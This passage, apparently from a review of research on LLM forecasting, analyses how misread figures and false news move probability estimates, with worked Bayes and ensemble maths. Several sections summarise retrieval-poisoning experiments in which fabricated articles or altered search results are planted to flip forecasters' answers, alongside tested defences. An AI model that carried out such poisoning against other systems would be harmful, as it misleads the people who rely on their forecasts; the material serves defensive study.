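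An earlier comparison found much less benefit from added information. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, first with no news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. The table averages their accuracy figures over the four models, with 25 questions in each category.

| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
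|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

Overall, the news made almost no difference, because gains in finance and sports cancelled out losses in entertainment and technology. The models, the newest of which was GPT-5, were older than those in Wang and colleagues' study, and they couldn't follow up on what they read. Each category had only 25 questions, so the smaller changes could easily be noise.

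The accuracy figures are safer to use than the paper's Brier scores, some of which can't be right. For example, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities matched its yes-or-no answers, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could be no higher than 0.34. Probably the model sometimes output its confidence in "no", and the scoring treated that number as the probability of "yes".

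Karkar and Chopra illustrate three ways news turned a correct answer into a wrong one, but don't count how often each occurred. In one, the model gave too much weight to rumours. The question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no with 0.85 confidence. With headlines that called such a rise likely, it answered yes with 0.65 confidence. The headlines described only a possibility, but the question required the tariffs to be in force.

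The second was a drift in definitions. A model correctly expected applications for MATS, an academic programme, to open in March. The search then returned snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to no. This is close to a pure data failure, because the snippets were about the wrong MATS and the model had been right before it read them. But the question mentioned applications, which was a clue that the snippets didn't fit.

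The third was a preference for recent items. The question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model predicted no because the index was struggling to get past 6,000. After reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it predicted yes with 0.54 confidence. The paper calls this overconfident, but 0.54 is close to even odds, and one wrong prediction can't show that the estimate was bad.

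### False memories and missing ones

The harm from bad input may also depend on whether it is a false fact or a gap. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, studied this for facts that models remember from training. They asked four models, without search, roughly 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had closed in 2023 or 2024. The models gave probabilities and reported any outcomes they remembered.

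For each question, the researchers found the ten most similar other questions and worked out how many of those outcomes the model recalled incorrectly and how many it couldn't recall at all. They then compared different models on the same question, using as the baseline a partly correct memory, which had the right outcome but some wrong details. Having one false memory in ten instead of a partly correct one was associated with a Brier score about 0.020 higher. The increase was only 0.007 when the memory was missing rather than false.

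False memories therefore appear to do about three times as much harm as missing ones, but the estimates are rough and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The paper calls the false memories "confident" because the models reported remembering an outcome, but the probabilities they gave in those cases were only moderately confident.

A larger problem is that the outcomes in this analysis were already known. The paper describes the results as forecasts, but its appendix shows that the main analysis used the questions from 2023 and 2024, which the models might partly remember. A model with a poor memory of one election could simply have a poor memory of a similar one too. On questions that were still open, models with better memories of similar events gave estimates closer to the market price on two of three measures, but those results don't distinguish false memories from missing ones. The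 amount of training data on a topic could also affect both memory and forecasting, as Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge.

Still, false facts are likely to do more harm than gaps, because a model that detects a missing fact can keep its estimate closer to 0.5 or to a base rate. In the deliveries example, the analyst who set the unlabelled row aside and answered 0.40 gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the pipeline's answer of 0.75 scores 0.56.

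Missing information can also lead to wrong estimates. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model on questions with retrieved news in the prompt. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when it didn't. Part of the difference may be that events with more news coverage are easier to predict.

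### Worst errors and average errors

A system's worst errors may have different causes from its average error. The merger study also measured how the average error changed when the researchers changed the model or its inputs. Training GPT-4o on earlier deals lowered its Brier score, again balanced between good and bad outcomes, from 0.201 to 0.151. This training removed a quarter of the error while the context stayed the same. Most of the improvement was in calibration, and the model became no better at telling risky deals from safe ones.

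The researchers then limited the system to a basic summary of each deal, without the findings of its more specialised research agents. The score worsened from 0.151 to 0.172. The extra research had improved the score by 0.021 on average, less than half the 0.050 gained by training the model to use the information it already had. This doesn't contradict the 60 in 100, because the experiment removed facts that the agents had found, while the 60 errors mostly involved facts that they had missed. The paper doesn't report how the forecasts would have changed with those missed facts added.

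FutureSearch has since built a test meant to distinguish good research from good judgement. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which uses 1,417 questions about past events and a frozen collection of 15 million documents. Every agent searches the same collection and leaves a full record of its reasoning, so a researcher can check whether an agent failed to find a document or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues point out that agents using a fixed collection can't find anything its builders didn't collect. Comparing the agents won't reveal such a gap, because they all lack the same facts.

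## How one wrong input moves the estimate

How far a wrong input moves an estimate depends on the calculation that connects the two. Some calculations shrink an error, some pass it on in full, and some enlarge it.

### Quantities

Suppose a pipeline estimates a quantity $y$ from several inputs, and one of them, $x$, is off by a small amount $\Delta x$. The error in the output is then roughly

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\,\Delta x$$

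The fraction is the sensitivity of the output to that input, or how much $y$ changes when $x$ goes up by one unit and nothing else changes. The approximation becomes inaccurate for large errors, so in those cases it is safer to redo the calculation with both the wrong and correct values of $x$.

When a pipeline adds figures, an error in one of them changes the total by the same amount. Suppose it adds the firm's deliveries in three regions, 30,000 + 17,000 + 1,000 = 48,000, but reads one figure as ten times its true size. If it misreads the largest figure, the total becomes 318,000, which is obviously too high. If it misreads the smallest, the total becomes 57,000, which is 19% too high but looks reasonable.

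Multiplication passes on the relative error. If $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$, then

$$\ln y = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3$$

and an error in $\ln x_1$ becomes exactly the same error in $\ln y$. Eight depots that each deliver 460 units a week for 13 weeks deliver 47,840 units. If the pipeline takes 460 for 4,600, the answer is ten times too large, and it stays ten times too large however many correct factors follow. A figure from the Gujarat accounts that is off by a factor of 100 because its unit is missing behaves the same way.

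Subtraction can make a small percentage error much bigger. A firm with revenue of $100 million and costs of $95 million makes a profit of $5 million. If the pipeline overstates revenue by 2%, the profit comes out at $7 million, 40% too high.

A threshold can also magnify an error. The deliveries question is whether the firm reaches 50,000 units, so the effect of an error depends on how close the estimate is to that number. Suppose the pipeline's uncertainty about deliveries follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5,000. A probability of 0.30 then corresponds to a central estimate of about 47,400 units, and 0.75 to about 53,400, so overstating deliveries by less than 13% is enough to raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.75. With a standard deviation of 2,500, the same two central estimates would give probabilities of 0.15 and 0.91. But if the central estimate had been 30,000,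 an extra 6,000 units would hardly have changed the probability.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses an index to measure how far a language model's answer follows a given source. The index is the distance from the other sources' average to the model's answer, divided by the distance from that average to the tested source's figure. An index of 0 means that the model gave the others' average, and 1 means that it adopted the source's figure. If one source gives 56,000 deliveries, the others average 46,000 and the model answers 53,000, the index is 7,000/10,000, or 0.7. If the index stays at 0.7, an error of 1,000 in the source's figure moves the answer by 700.

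### Probabilities

For a probability, the natural unit of error is the odds, $p/(1-p)$. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. In the deliveries example, the correct probability of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7. The misread fragment moves the pipeline to 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1:

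$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}=\frac{3}{7}, \qquad \frac{3}{7}\times 7 = 3, \qquad \frac{3}{1+3}=0.75$$

The fragment therefore has the same effect on the estimate as evidence that is seven times more probable if the firm hits its target than if it misses. The false 1.95 in log odds is the natural logarithm of 7.

The language model probably doesn't do this calculation. The 7 comes from comparing two outputs, and it measures how strong real evidence would have to be to have the same effect. It is also the ratio of the row's factor when misread to its factor when read correctly. High production does make high deliveries somewhat more likely, so the row might deserve a factor of 1.5 when read correctly. In that case the odds before the table were 2 to 7, and the misreading gave the row a factor of 10.5.

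The same false evidence moves some forecasts much more than others:

| Probability on correct data | After false 7-to-1 evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | +0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | +0.375 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.08 |

A wrong input of this strength can move the estimate by at most about 0.451, whatever the starting point, and the deliveries forecast moved by nearly that much. Cancelling the error would take genuine evidence of 7 to 1 in the other direction. Two independent items at 2 to 1 each wouldn't be enough, because together they give only 4 to 1, but three would give 8 to 1.

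Retrieved text can shift a real forecaster's estimate by much more than this. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added false news articles to a collection of 17.4 million genuine ones, then used 500 questions with known outcomes to test three forecasters built on small open models. One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. With five false articles in the collection, one forecaster's probability rose from 0.15 to 0.95, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of more than 100.

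On average, five false articles that pointed to yes raised one forecaster's probability by 0.215, while five balanced articles on the same topics raised it by 0.036. A single false article moved 56% of the forecasts that disagreed with it across 0.5, and ten moved 89%. The small models were unstable enough that 12% of forecasts changed sides when the researchers simply reran them, so some of the forecasts would have crossed anyway.

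### A story built on a wrong premise

A wrong input does extra damage when the model draws conclusions from it and then counts them as further evidence. Suppose the model in the deliveries example reasons that a firm with such high "deliveries" must have strong demand and no shipping problems. If it treats each conclusion as new evidence that doubles the odds, the odds rise from 3:1 to 12:1 and the probability from 0.75 to 0.92. Neither conclusion should have raised the estimate, because both came from the misread row.

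Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, found something similar in AI research agents. They gave the agents 500 tasks, such as predicting which line of AI research would gain momentum, and let them read only papers published before a cutoff date. They then compared the answers with what the field did next. One agent followed a fixed sequence of planning and review. Examining its poor answers, the researchers found that this coherent structure could turn a wrong early idea "into a complete causal story".

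In one case, the agent had to predict the next step for a family of methods that adapt language models with little compute. It predicted a standard scorecard for evaluating them, but the reference answer was a new kind of method. The agent's prediction scored 0.84 out of 1 for how well its main points could be traced to the evidence and 0.73 for how persuasive a reviewer would find it, but zero for factual accuracy.

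Tian and colleagues don't count how often this happened, and the structure wasn't harmful overall. This agent had the smallest share of very low scores for matching later developments, 17.5%, compared with 21.5% for models without retrieved papers. The papers were genuine, so the wrong premise was a reasoning failure in the agent's own reading of them. A false figure that enters at the same early stage would probably spread in much the same way, since the later steps build on the premise wherever it came from.

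### Averaging runs that share a source

Alur and colleagues average ten agents because single runs are unstable. Averaging does reduce the part of the error that varies from run to run, but it can't touch the part that every run has in common. Let each run's error be a common bias $b$ plus a random part with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the random parts of any two runs. The mean squared error of an average of $N$ runs is

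$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Only the last term shrinks as $N$ grows. If $\rho$ is zero, the variance falls to $\sigma^2/N$, which is the usual argument for averaging. If $\rho$ is 0.5, no number of runs can bring it below half of its original value. One can also express this as the number of independent runs that would be equally useful,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

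which for ten runs with a correlation of 0.5 is only 1.8. The bias $b$ isn't affected by $N$ at all.

If all ten agents in the deliveries example read the same headerless fragment, each outputs 0.75 and so does the average. A thousand agents would give 0.75 too. If only some of them read it, the result depends on how many, and on whether the system takes the mean or the median:

| Agents that read the fragment, out of 10 | Mean | Median |
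|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As more agents read the fragment, the mean rises steadily, while the median barely moves until half of them have read it and then jumps. Lu and Zhang saw this pattern when they had a forecaster make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. One false article moved the result by only 0.028, but five moved it by 0.132, because they outnumbered the genuine articles the forecaster had kept.

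Alur and colleagues found that a language model asked to read all the forecasts and produce a final one did worse than the simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. In the deliveries example, an outlier could come from the only agent that misread the table or the only one that found the header.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error is shared when the same model answers a question repeatedly. They asked 15 small and medium-sized open models to estimate 529 quantities that can only be guessed at, and collected 2.5 million answers. On each question, a model's answers varied independently around their average. But that average was often far from the truth, and this shared error made up about 91% of the variance across questions. Thirty runs were therefore equivalent to about 1.1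 independent ones. Combining thirty runs reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%, whereas runs with no shared error would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

Letting the runs debate their answers for three rounds cut the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. These models had no search tool, so the shared error came from the models themselves, but the same algebra applies to an error in a fragment that every agent reads.

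Using models from different companies removes less of the shared error than one might expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, without search, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. However, the correlation doesn't measure only shared mistakes, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who each gave an event its true probability of 0.70 would have perfectly correlated errors by this definition. The models tested are also old now.

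In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models from three vendors answer factual questions from the same retrieved passages and compared their answers. When false passages dominated the set, the models agreed at a rate of up to 0.96 while giving the planted wrong answer almost 99% of the time. The researchers conclude that independence comes from separate sources rather than separate vendors.

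Models can also share a reasoning error when the data are correct. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models that had to decide whether a US bill with Medicaid cuts above a certain size would become law. All three read the figures correctly and found that the cuts would probably be large enough, but answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that a bill had been signed. A vote among them couldn't reveal the mistake. Unanimous agreement on a wrong answer doesn't show whether the data or the reasoning was at fault.

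Combining forecasters can still be worthwhile. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that, on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, the benefit came from combining accurate models whose errors were not strongly correlated. The same limit applies to ordinary statistical models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of infectious disease forecasts, an ensemble improved on a simple baseline by 34%, while an ensemble of unbiased models with independent errors would in theory have improved on it by 97%.

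### One report, many copies

If a pipeline counts copies of one report as separate evidence, it can move the estimate further than the report justifies, even if the report is true. Suppose a news agency reports that the firm's deliveries are going well, and the report warrants a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability should rise from 0.30 to 0.46. If five websites reprint the story and the pipeline treats each as independent, the ratio becomes $2^5 = 32$ and the probability rises to 0.93.

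Log odds from different pieces of evidence can be added only when the evidence is independent given the true answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about votes among agents and describes a method that discounts votes that just follow others. The same correction would work for news reports, so that five reprints of a story count as one report.

Language models seem to notice when a source is repeated, but not when different-looking sources share an origin. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 requests for advice in areas such as health and finance, and altered some search results to support a false recommendation. Repeating the same source didn't make the models more likely to adopt the recommendation, but adding sources that looked different did. With three seemingly independent sources,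 the models adopted it in 25% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Lu and Zhang found that an article's publisher had no effect on their forecasters' estimates. Five false articles moved the estimate by 0.21 whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. A forecaster that ignores the publisher is unlikely to detect that five publishers took their story from the same source.

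Copying can also happen inside a pipeline, when agents pass summaries to one another. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which several agents read the same feed and judged a false rumour. The rumour was accepted in more than half of the outcomes, both when the agents voted and when another model reviewed their conclusions, even though the reviewer could read the original material. Each round of summarising makes the common source harder to see, and one agent's guess can reach the next agent as an established fact.

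### One false article

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) is the most direct test of a single wrong input on current systems. (Stadie also co-wrote the AIA Forecaster report.) Zhang and Stadie tested eight forecasting systems and five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. For each question, they prepared one false news article that supported a particular answer. The systems searched fixed archives of genuine news from 2026, and none of the false articles went on the web.

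The researchers first gave the false article directly to the model, along with four genuine passages. Of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82% switched to the article's side on the share-price questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. When the researchers reran the share-price forecasts without the false article, 17% switched. On the share-price questions, the false article moved the predicted return by a median of 1 percentage point, five times as much as a genuine new article in the same position.

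They then put the article in the archive and let each system search as usual. The table compares a system that searches once with versions of the AIA Forecaster and an xAI system, both rebuilt from public descriptions.

| | Single search | AIA Forecaster | xAI's Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the article (share prices) | 17% | 88% | 90% |
| Switched sides: share prices | 33% | 33% | 41% |
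| Switched sides: sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Switched sides: politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Switched sides: economic data | 30% | 46% | 57% |

The larger systems found the article far more often because they search more. If ten agents each had a 17% chance of finding it and searched independently, at least one would find it about 84% of the time. This is only a rough explanation, because the actual agents could each search up to six times and their searches overlapped. Searching more thoroughly makes these systems more likely to find a delivery figure, whether it is correct or wrong.

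On share prices, the AIA Forecaster usually found the article but switched no more often than the single search, which rarely found it. About 20% of the single search's opposing forecasts switched even when it hadn't found the article.

Averaging the AIA Forecaster's ten agents gave little protection. When the researchers ensured that the systems read the false article, it changed 60% of the single-search system's decisions, 39% of an individual AIA agent's decisions and 34% of the AIA Forecaster's final decisions. Most of the improvement came before averaging, because each agent read about 22 passages and the false one was a smaller part of its input. The supervisor flagged the event as weakly sourced in 29% of these runs, but it could replace the average only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

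Average accuracy hid the harm from misleading articles. On the share-price questions, the single-search systems predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, which was offset in the average by a rise from 46% to 86% when the article happened to point the right way.

These rates are probably higher than the rates for accidental errors. Each false article was about the exact event in the question, while a stale figure or a table fragment is usually less closely related. The archives also held only 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so a false article might be harder to find on the open web. The deliveries fragment resembles the false articles more than most accidental errors do, because it seems to answer the question directly.

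Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences. In the first, a model reads each retrieved passage and removes any it classifies as fabricated. This filtered out nearly all of the false articles and cut the switching rate on share prices from 74% to 23%, but it also removed 34% of the genuine passages. The model cannot check events after its knowledge cutoff, so it can mistake real news for invented news. The second defence divides the archive into eight parts, runs one forecast on each and takes the median, so that a single article can influence only one of the eight forecasts. This cut the switching rate from 82% to 14%.

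With both defences together, one false article switched 11% of opposing forecasts, about the same as the 9% that switched in a rerun of the undefended eight-forecast system without any false article. But the combined system discarded 39% of the genuine news it retrieved and made 48 model calls per question instead of one. Even with no false article, it changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for an ordinary rerun, although its accuracy wasn't measurably worse. Sixteen altered copies of a single article still raised the switching rate to 18%. Dividing the archive also requires control over it, which a pipeline that searches the open web doesn't have.

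## Why confidence stays high when the data are bad

In most experiments, models given bad data lower their confidence far too little, and some kinds of bad input even raise it. Lower confidence would help a pipeline that can't filter out every bad figure, because a misread table would then make its answer less accurate but not confidently wrong.

### What confidence ought to do

Suppose a figure has a probability $r$ of being wrong. The forecast should then be a weighted average:

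$$p = (1-r)\,p_{\text{with}} + r\,p_{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the forecast that assumes the figure is correct, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the forecast without it. In the deliveries example, the forecast is 0.75 if the row counts deliveries and 0.30 if it doesn't. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the forecast should be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66.

The formula also limits how high or low the forecast can go. Suppose the row showed 60,000 deliveries already, enough to meet the target. If that figure were certain to be correct, the forecast should be 1, but with $r$ at 0.2 it should be only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.86. Likewise, if the figure seemed to rule the target out, the forecast should be no lower than 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

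| Probability that the figure is wrong | Forecast if the figure points to 0.75 | Forecast if the figure looks conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When $r$ is 0.2, a row that looks like 7-to-1 evidence is only about 4.5-to-1 evidence, and a row that looks conclusive is about 14-to-1 evidence.

A value of 0.2 is plausible. If a forecast depends on five figures, and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

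The right value of $r$ also depends on the figure. It should be higher when the row has no header or the number is surprising. If the regional figures add up to 318,000 deliveries for a firm that usually delivers about 48,000, a misreading is much more likely than a sixfold jump in deliveries.

Using 0.30 as the forecast without the figure assumes that the row must count production if it doesn't count deliveries. An analyst who had no idea what the row counted, and would answer 0.40 from the other evidence, should arrive at 0.68, with a ceiling of 0.88.

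A pipeline that treats every such figure as correct will be overconfident even if it reasons perfectly. If one figure in five is wrong, then over many questions like this one, the events it forecasts at 0.75 will happen 66% of the time.

The formula is a simple case of a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Ordinary Bayesian updating treats evidence as certain once it has arrived. Jeffrey considered someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and thinks it is green, but can't exclude blue or violet. His rule takes the probability of a conclusion $H$ under each possibility $E_i$ and weights it by how likely that possibility now seems:

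$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid E_i)\,P_{\text{new}}(E_i)$$

In the deliveries question, the row either counts deliveries or it doesn't. The rule assumes that the poor light changes only how likely each colour is, not what each colour would imply.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) applies the same average to whole arguments, in particular arguments that a disaster, such as one caused by a particle collider, is extremely unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A very low or very high probability is therefore reliable only if the data and reasoning behind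 it are reliable too.

### Contradictory and irrelevant passages

Confidence should fall when sources disagree, because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in four small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters). Each model answered factual questions from four public test sets using Wikipedia passages, and stated its confidence as a percentage. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method.

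The models were overconfident even without retrieved passages, when their average ECE was higher still, between 0.54 and 0.68. But how much retrieval helped depended heavily on what it returned. In a controlled version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues chose the passages themselves and used another model to write the unhelpful ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four test sets.

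| Passages in the prompt | ECE |
|---|---|
| The correct passage alone | 0.09 |
| The correct passage and two on the same topic that don't answer the question | 0.14 |
| The correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.16 |
| The correct passage and two false ones | 0.45 to 0.53, depending on their order |
| False passages only | 0.78 |

For the two models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the contradictory passages raised ECE by 0.32 and 0.35 on two of the test sets, from about 0.1 to more than 0.4. (The paper prints these increases as 31.6% and 35.1%, but its detailed results show that they are percentage points.) The models settled on one answer and, on average, stated about as much confidence in it as they had when given only the correct passage, so the rise in ECE came from a drop in accuracy that their confidence didn't reflect.

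Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence, even though the correct passage was still there. For example, one question about the Paris climate agreement came with a passage on making sourdough bread. Such a passage should not change the forecast. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text itself makes the models more certain.

They propose three rules for how a model ought to behave:

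- If retrieved passages contradict each other, the model should set them aside and answer from its own memory, with whatever confidence that memory warrants.
- If some passages are irrelevant, the answer and the confidence should be the same as they would be without those passages.
- If no passage helps, the model should again answer from memory.

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for all four models compared with a plain prompt. Training the models on about 2,000 examples that followed the rules brought the total reduction to between 0.09 and 0.15. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points for three of the models and fell by about five for Llama.

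The rule about contradictions can lead a model to discard a correct passage along with the wrong ones. In one example, the question was which planet a character in *The Simpsons* comes from, and three passages named three different planets, one of them correct. With a plain prompt, Llama gave one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the contradiction, discarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which none of them mentioned, with 10% confidence. The low confidence was much better suited to a wrong answer, but picking one of the three planets at random would have given a one-in-three chance of being right.

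A more serious objection is that the model's memory may be out of date. Liu and colleagues accept this, and say that the rule is meant to keep confidence cautious, not to find the right answer in every conflict. Outdated memory is a severe limitation for forecasting, because the model has no memory of recent events. Suppose two articles disagree about the firm's deliveries this quarter, and one would justify a forecast of 0.75 and the other 0.30. If there is no reason to favour either, weighting them equally gives 0.525. Discarding both articles also discards whatever they agree on.

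The rules wouldn't help with the headerless row either. It is the only passage that appears to answer the question, so it doesn't conflict with any other passage, and the prompt includes an instruction to rely on such a passage.

Larger models also abandon correct answers when given false passages. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 factual questions about common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. Yigit-Sert then repeated the questions with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that the models abandoned.

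| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

Even with no false passages (the top row), GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers. With three false passages it lost 42, so only 14 of the losses are clearly attributable to false information. The "clean" passages came from an automatic Wikipedia search that nobody checked by hand, and some probably didn't contain the answer.

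Yigit-Sert also scored how firmly the models worded their wrong answers, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.2 points higher with one false passage than with none, and 1.6 points higher with three. Llama's scored 0.9 points higher with one and 1.6 points higher with three.

These increases are so large that the wrong answers under clean retrieval must have scored below about 0.4 on average. Many of them may have been statements that the passages didn't settle the question, which the study counted as incorrect. If so, the models expressed doubt when the passages lacked an answer, but not when a false passage supplied one. We would expect this if models become cautious when a figure is missing but not when it is wrong.

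Tone is a rough measure of confidence, though, and one person assigned the scores. Yigit-Sert also told the model that wrote the false passages to sound confident and informative, so GPT-4o and Llama may have partly copied the style of those passages.

Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty without asking it for a percentage or judging its tone. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) turned questions from fields such as healthcare and programming into multiple choice. For each question, they used the model's probabilities to build a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. A small set means the model has ruled out most of the options. The more accurate retrieval systems usually produced smaller sets, but this relationship no longer held when the retrieved text was irrelevant or noisy. A small set is therefore weak evidence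 of a correct answer unless we also know that the retrieval worked.

### When one true fact seems to make things worse

The deliveries fragment gives the model partial information, a true number without its label. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) argues that giving a model only the first piece of a chain of facts can make it more confidently wrong, even though that piece brings it closer to the answer.

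Lathkar used 160 questions that each take three steps to answer. A made-up example is "In which country was the founder of the company that makes this car born?", which requires finding the company, then the founder, then the country of birth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question using retrieved passages, and Lathkar added zero, one, two or three correct intermediate facts to the prompt.

| Correct facts added | Index |
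|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

The index is meant to measure how often confidence goes with error. It rises after one fact, but after three it falls close to 0.5, which means no relationship. Lathkar argues that this happens because one confirmed step commits the model to a line of reasoning, and the model then fills in the remaining steps from memory in fluent, specific prose.

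This is a plausible account of what a fragment might do, but the index uses a stand-in for errors. For each question, Lathkar compared ordinary retrieval with a more resource-intensive method that follows links between facts, and recorded whether the link-following method scored better. Given one question where it did and one where it didn't, the index is the probability that the model's answer to the first sounded more confident. Confidence here means wording with few hedging phrases and many names.

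The more resource-intensive method can win even when both answers are poor, or when the ordinary answer is partly right. A bigger problem is that Lathkar kept these labels fixed as he added facts. If the first fact lets the model correctly answer a question it had got wrong, its answer will probably sound more confident, and rightly so, but the question will still carry the label that stands for an error. The index could therefore rise because the model became both more confident and more accurate. The fall after three facts doesn't rule this out, because once the model has every fact it may sound confident on all the questions, which would bring the index back to 0.5.

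The increase from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small. The reported significance tests compare each value with 0.5, not with the other value. With 160 questions, a standard approximation gives each value an uncertainty of roughly 0.04, about as large as the increase. Asking the same questions each time should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but showing that the increase is real would still require a test of the difference.

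Other results in the paper are mixed. After one fact, the index fell from 0.682 to 0.676 on 264 two-step questions and from 0.672 to 0.649 on 76 four-step questions. Lathkar proposes a law that the index peaks after a third of the steps, rounded down, and lists a weaker rise on four-step questions among the law's successful predictions, although the detailed results show a fall. The index peaked after two facts for Claude Haiku and didn't rise after one for Llama 3.1 8B.

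Lathkar also tested for the effect without relying on wording, by having GPT-4o answer each question three times and measuring how much the answers agreed. Agreement rose slightly after one fact (p = 0.069) on the questions where the expensive method had won, and barely changed on the others. This is consistent with the explanation but too weak to confirm it.

The experiment therefore raises a possibility about fragments but doesn't establish it. In a better test, researchers would give the model part of a table, such as the headerless row, then restore the header, the unit and the date one at a time, comparing the model's stated probability with the outcome at each step.

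### Real and invented market data

A model that can't detect a false number can't lower its confidence in response to it. It could still lower its confidence if it recognised that even correct numbers wouldn't answer the question. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested this with questions about whether the price of a share or cryptocurrency would be higher after a few weeks, which is close to a coin flip.

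Aggarwal gave 12 models the kind of market data panel a trader might use. Each model could give a probability, ask to search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. The main measure, "commitment", is the share of cases where the model gave a probability. Every model saw different versions of the panel for each of 24 combinations of asset and date.

| Panel | Commitment |
|---|---|
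| Thin panel | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators replaced with values from an earlier date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number replaced with values from another date | 36.8% |

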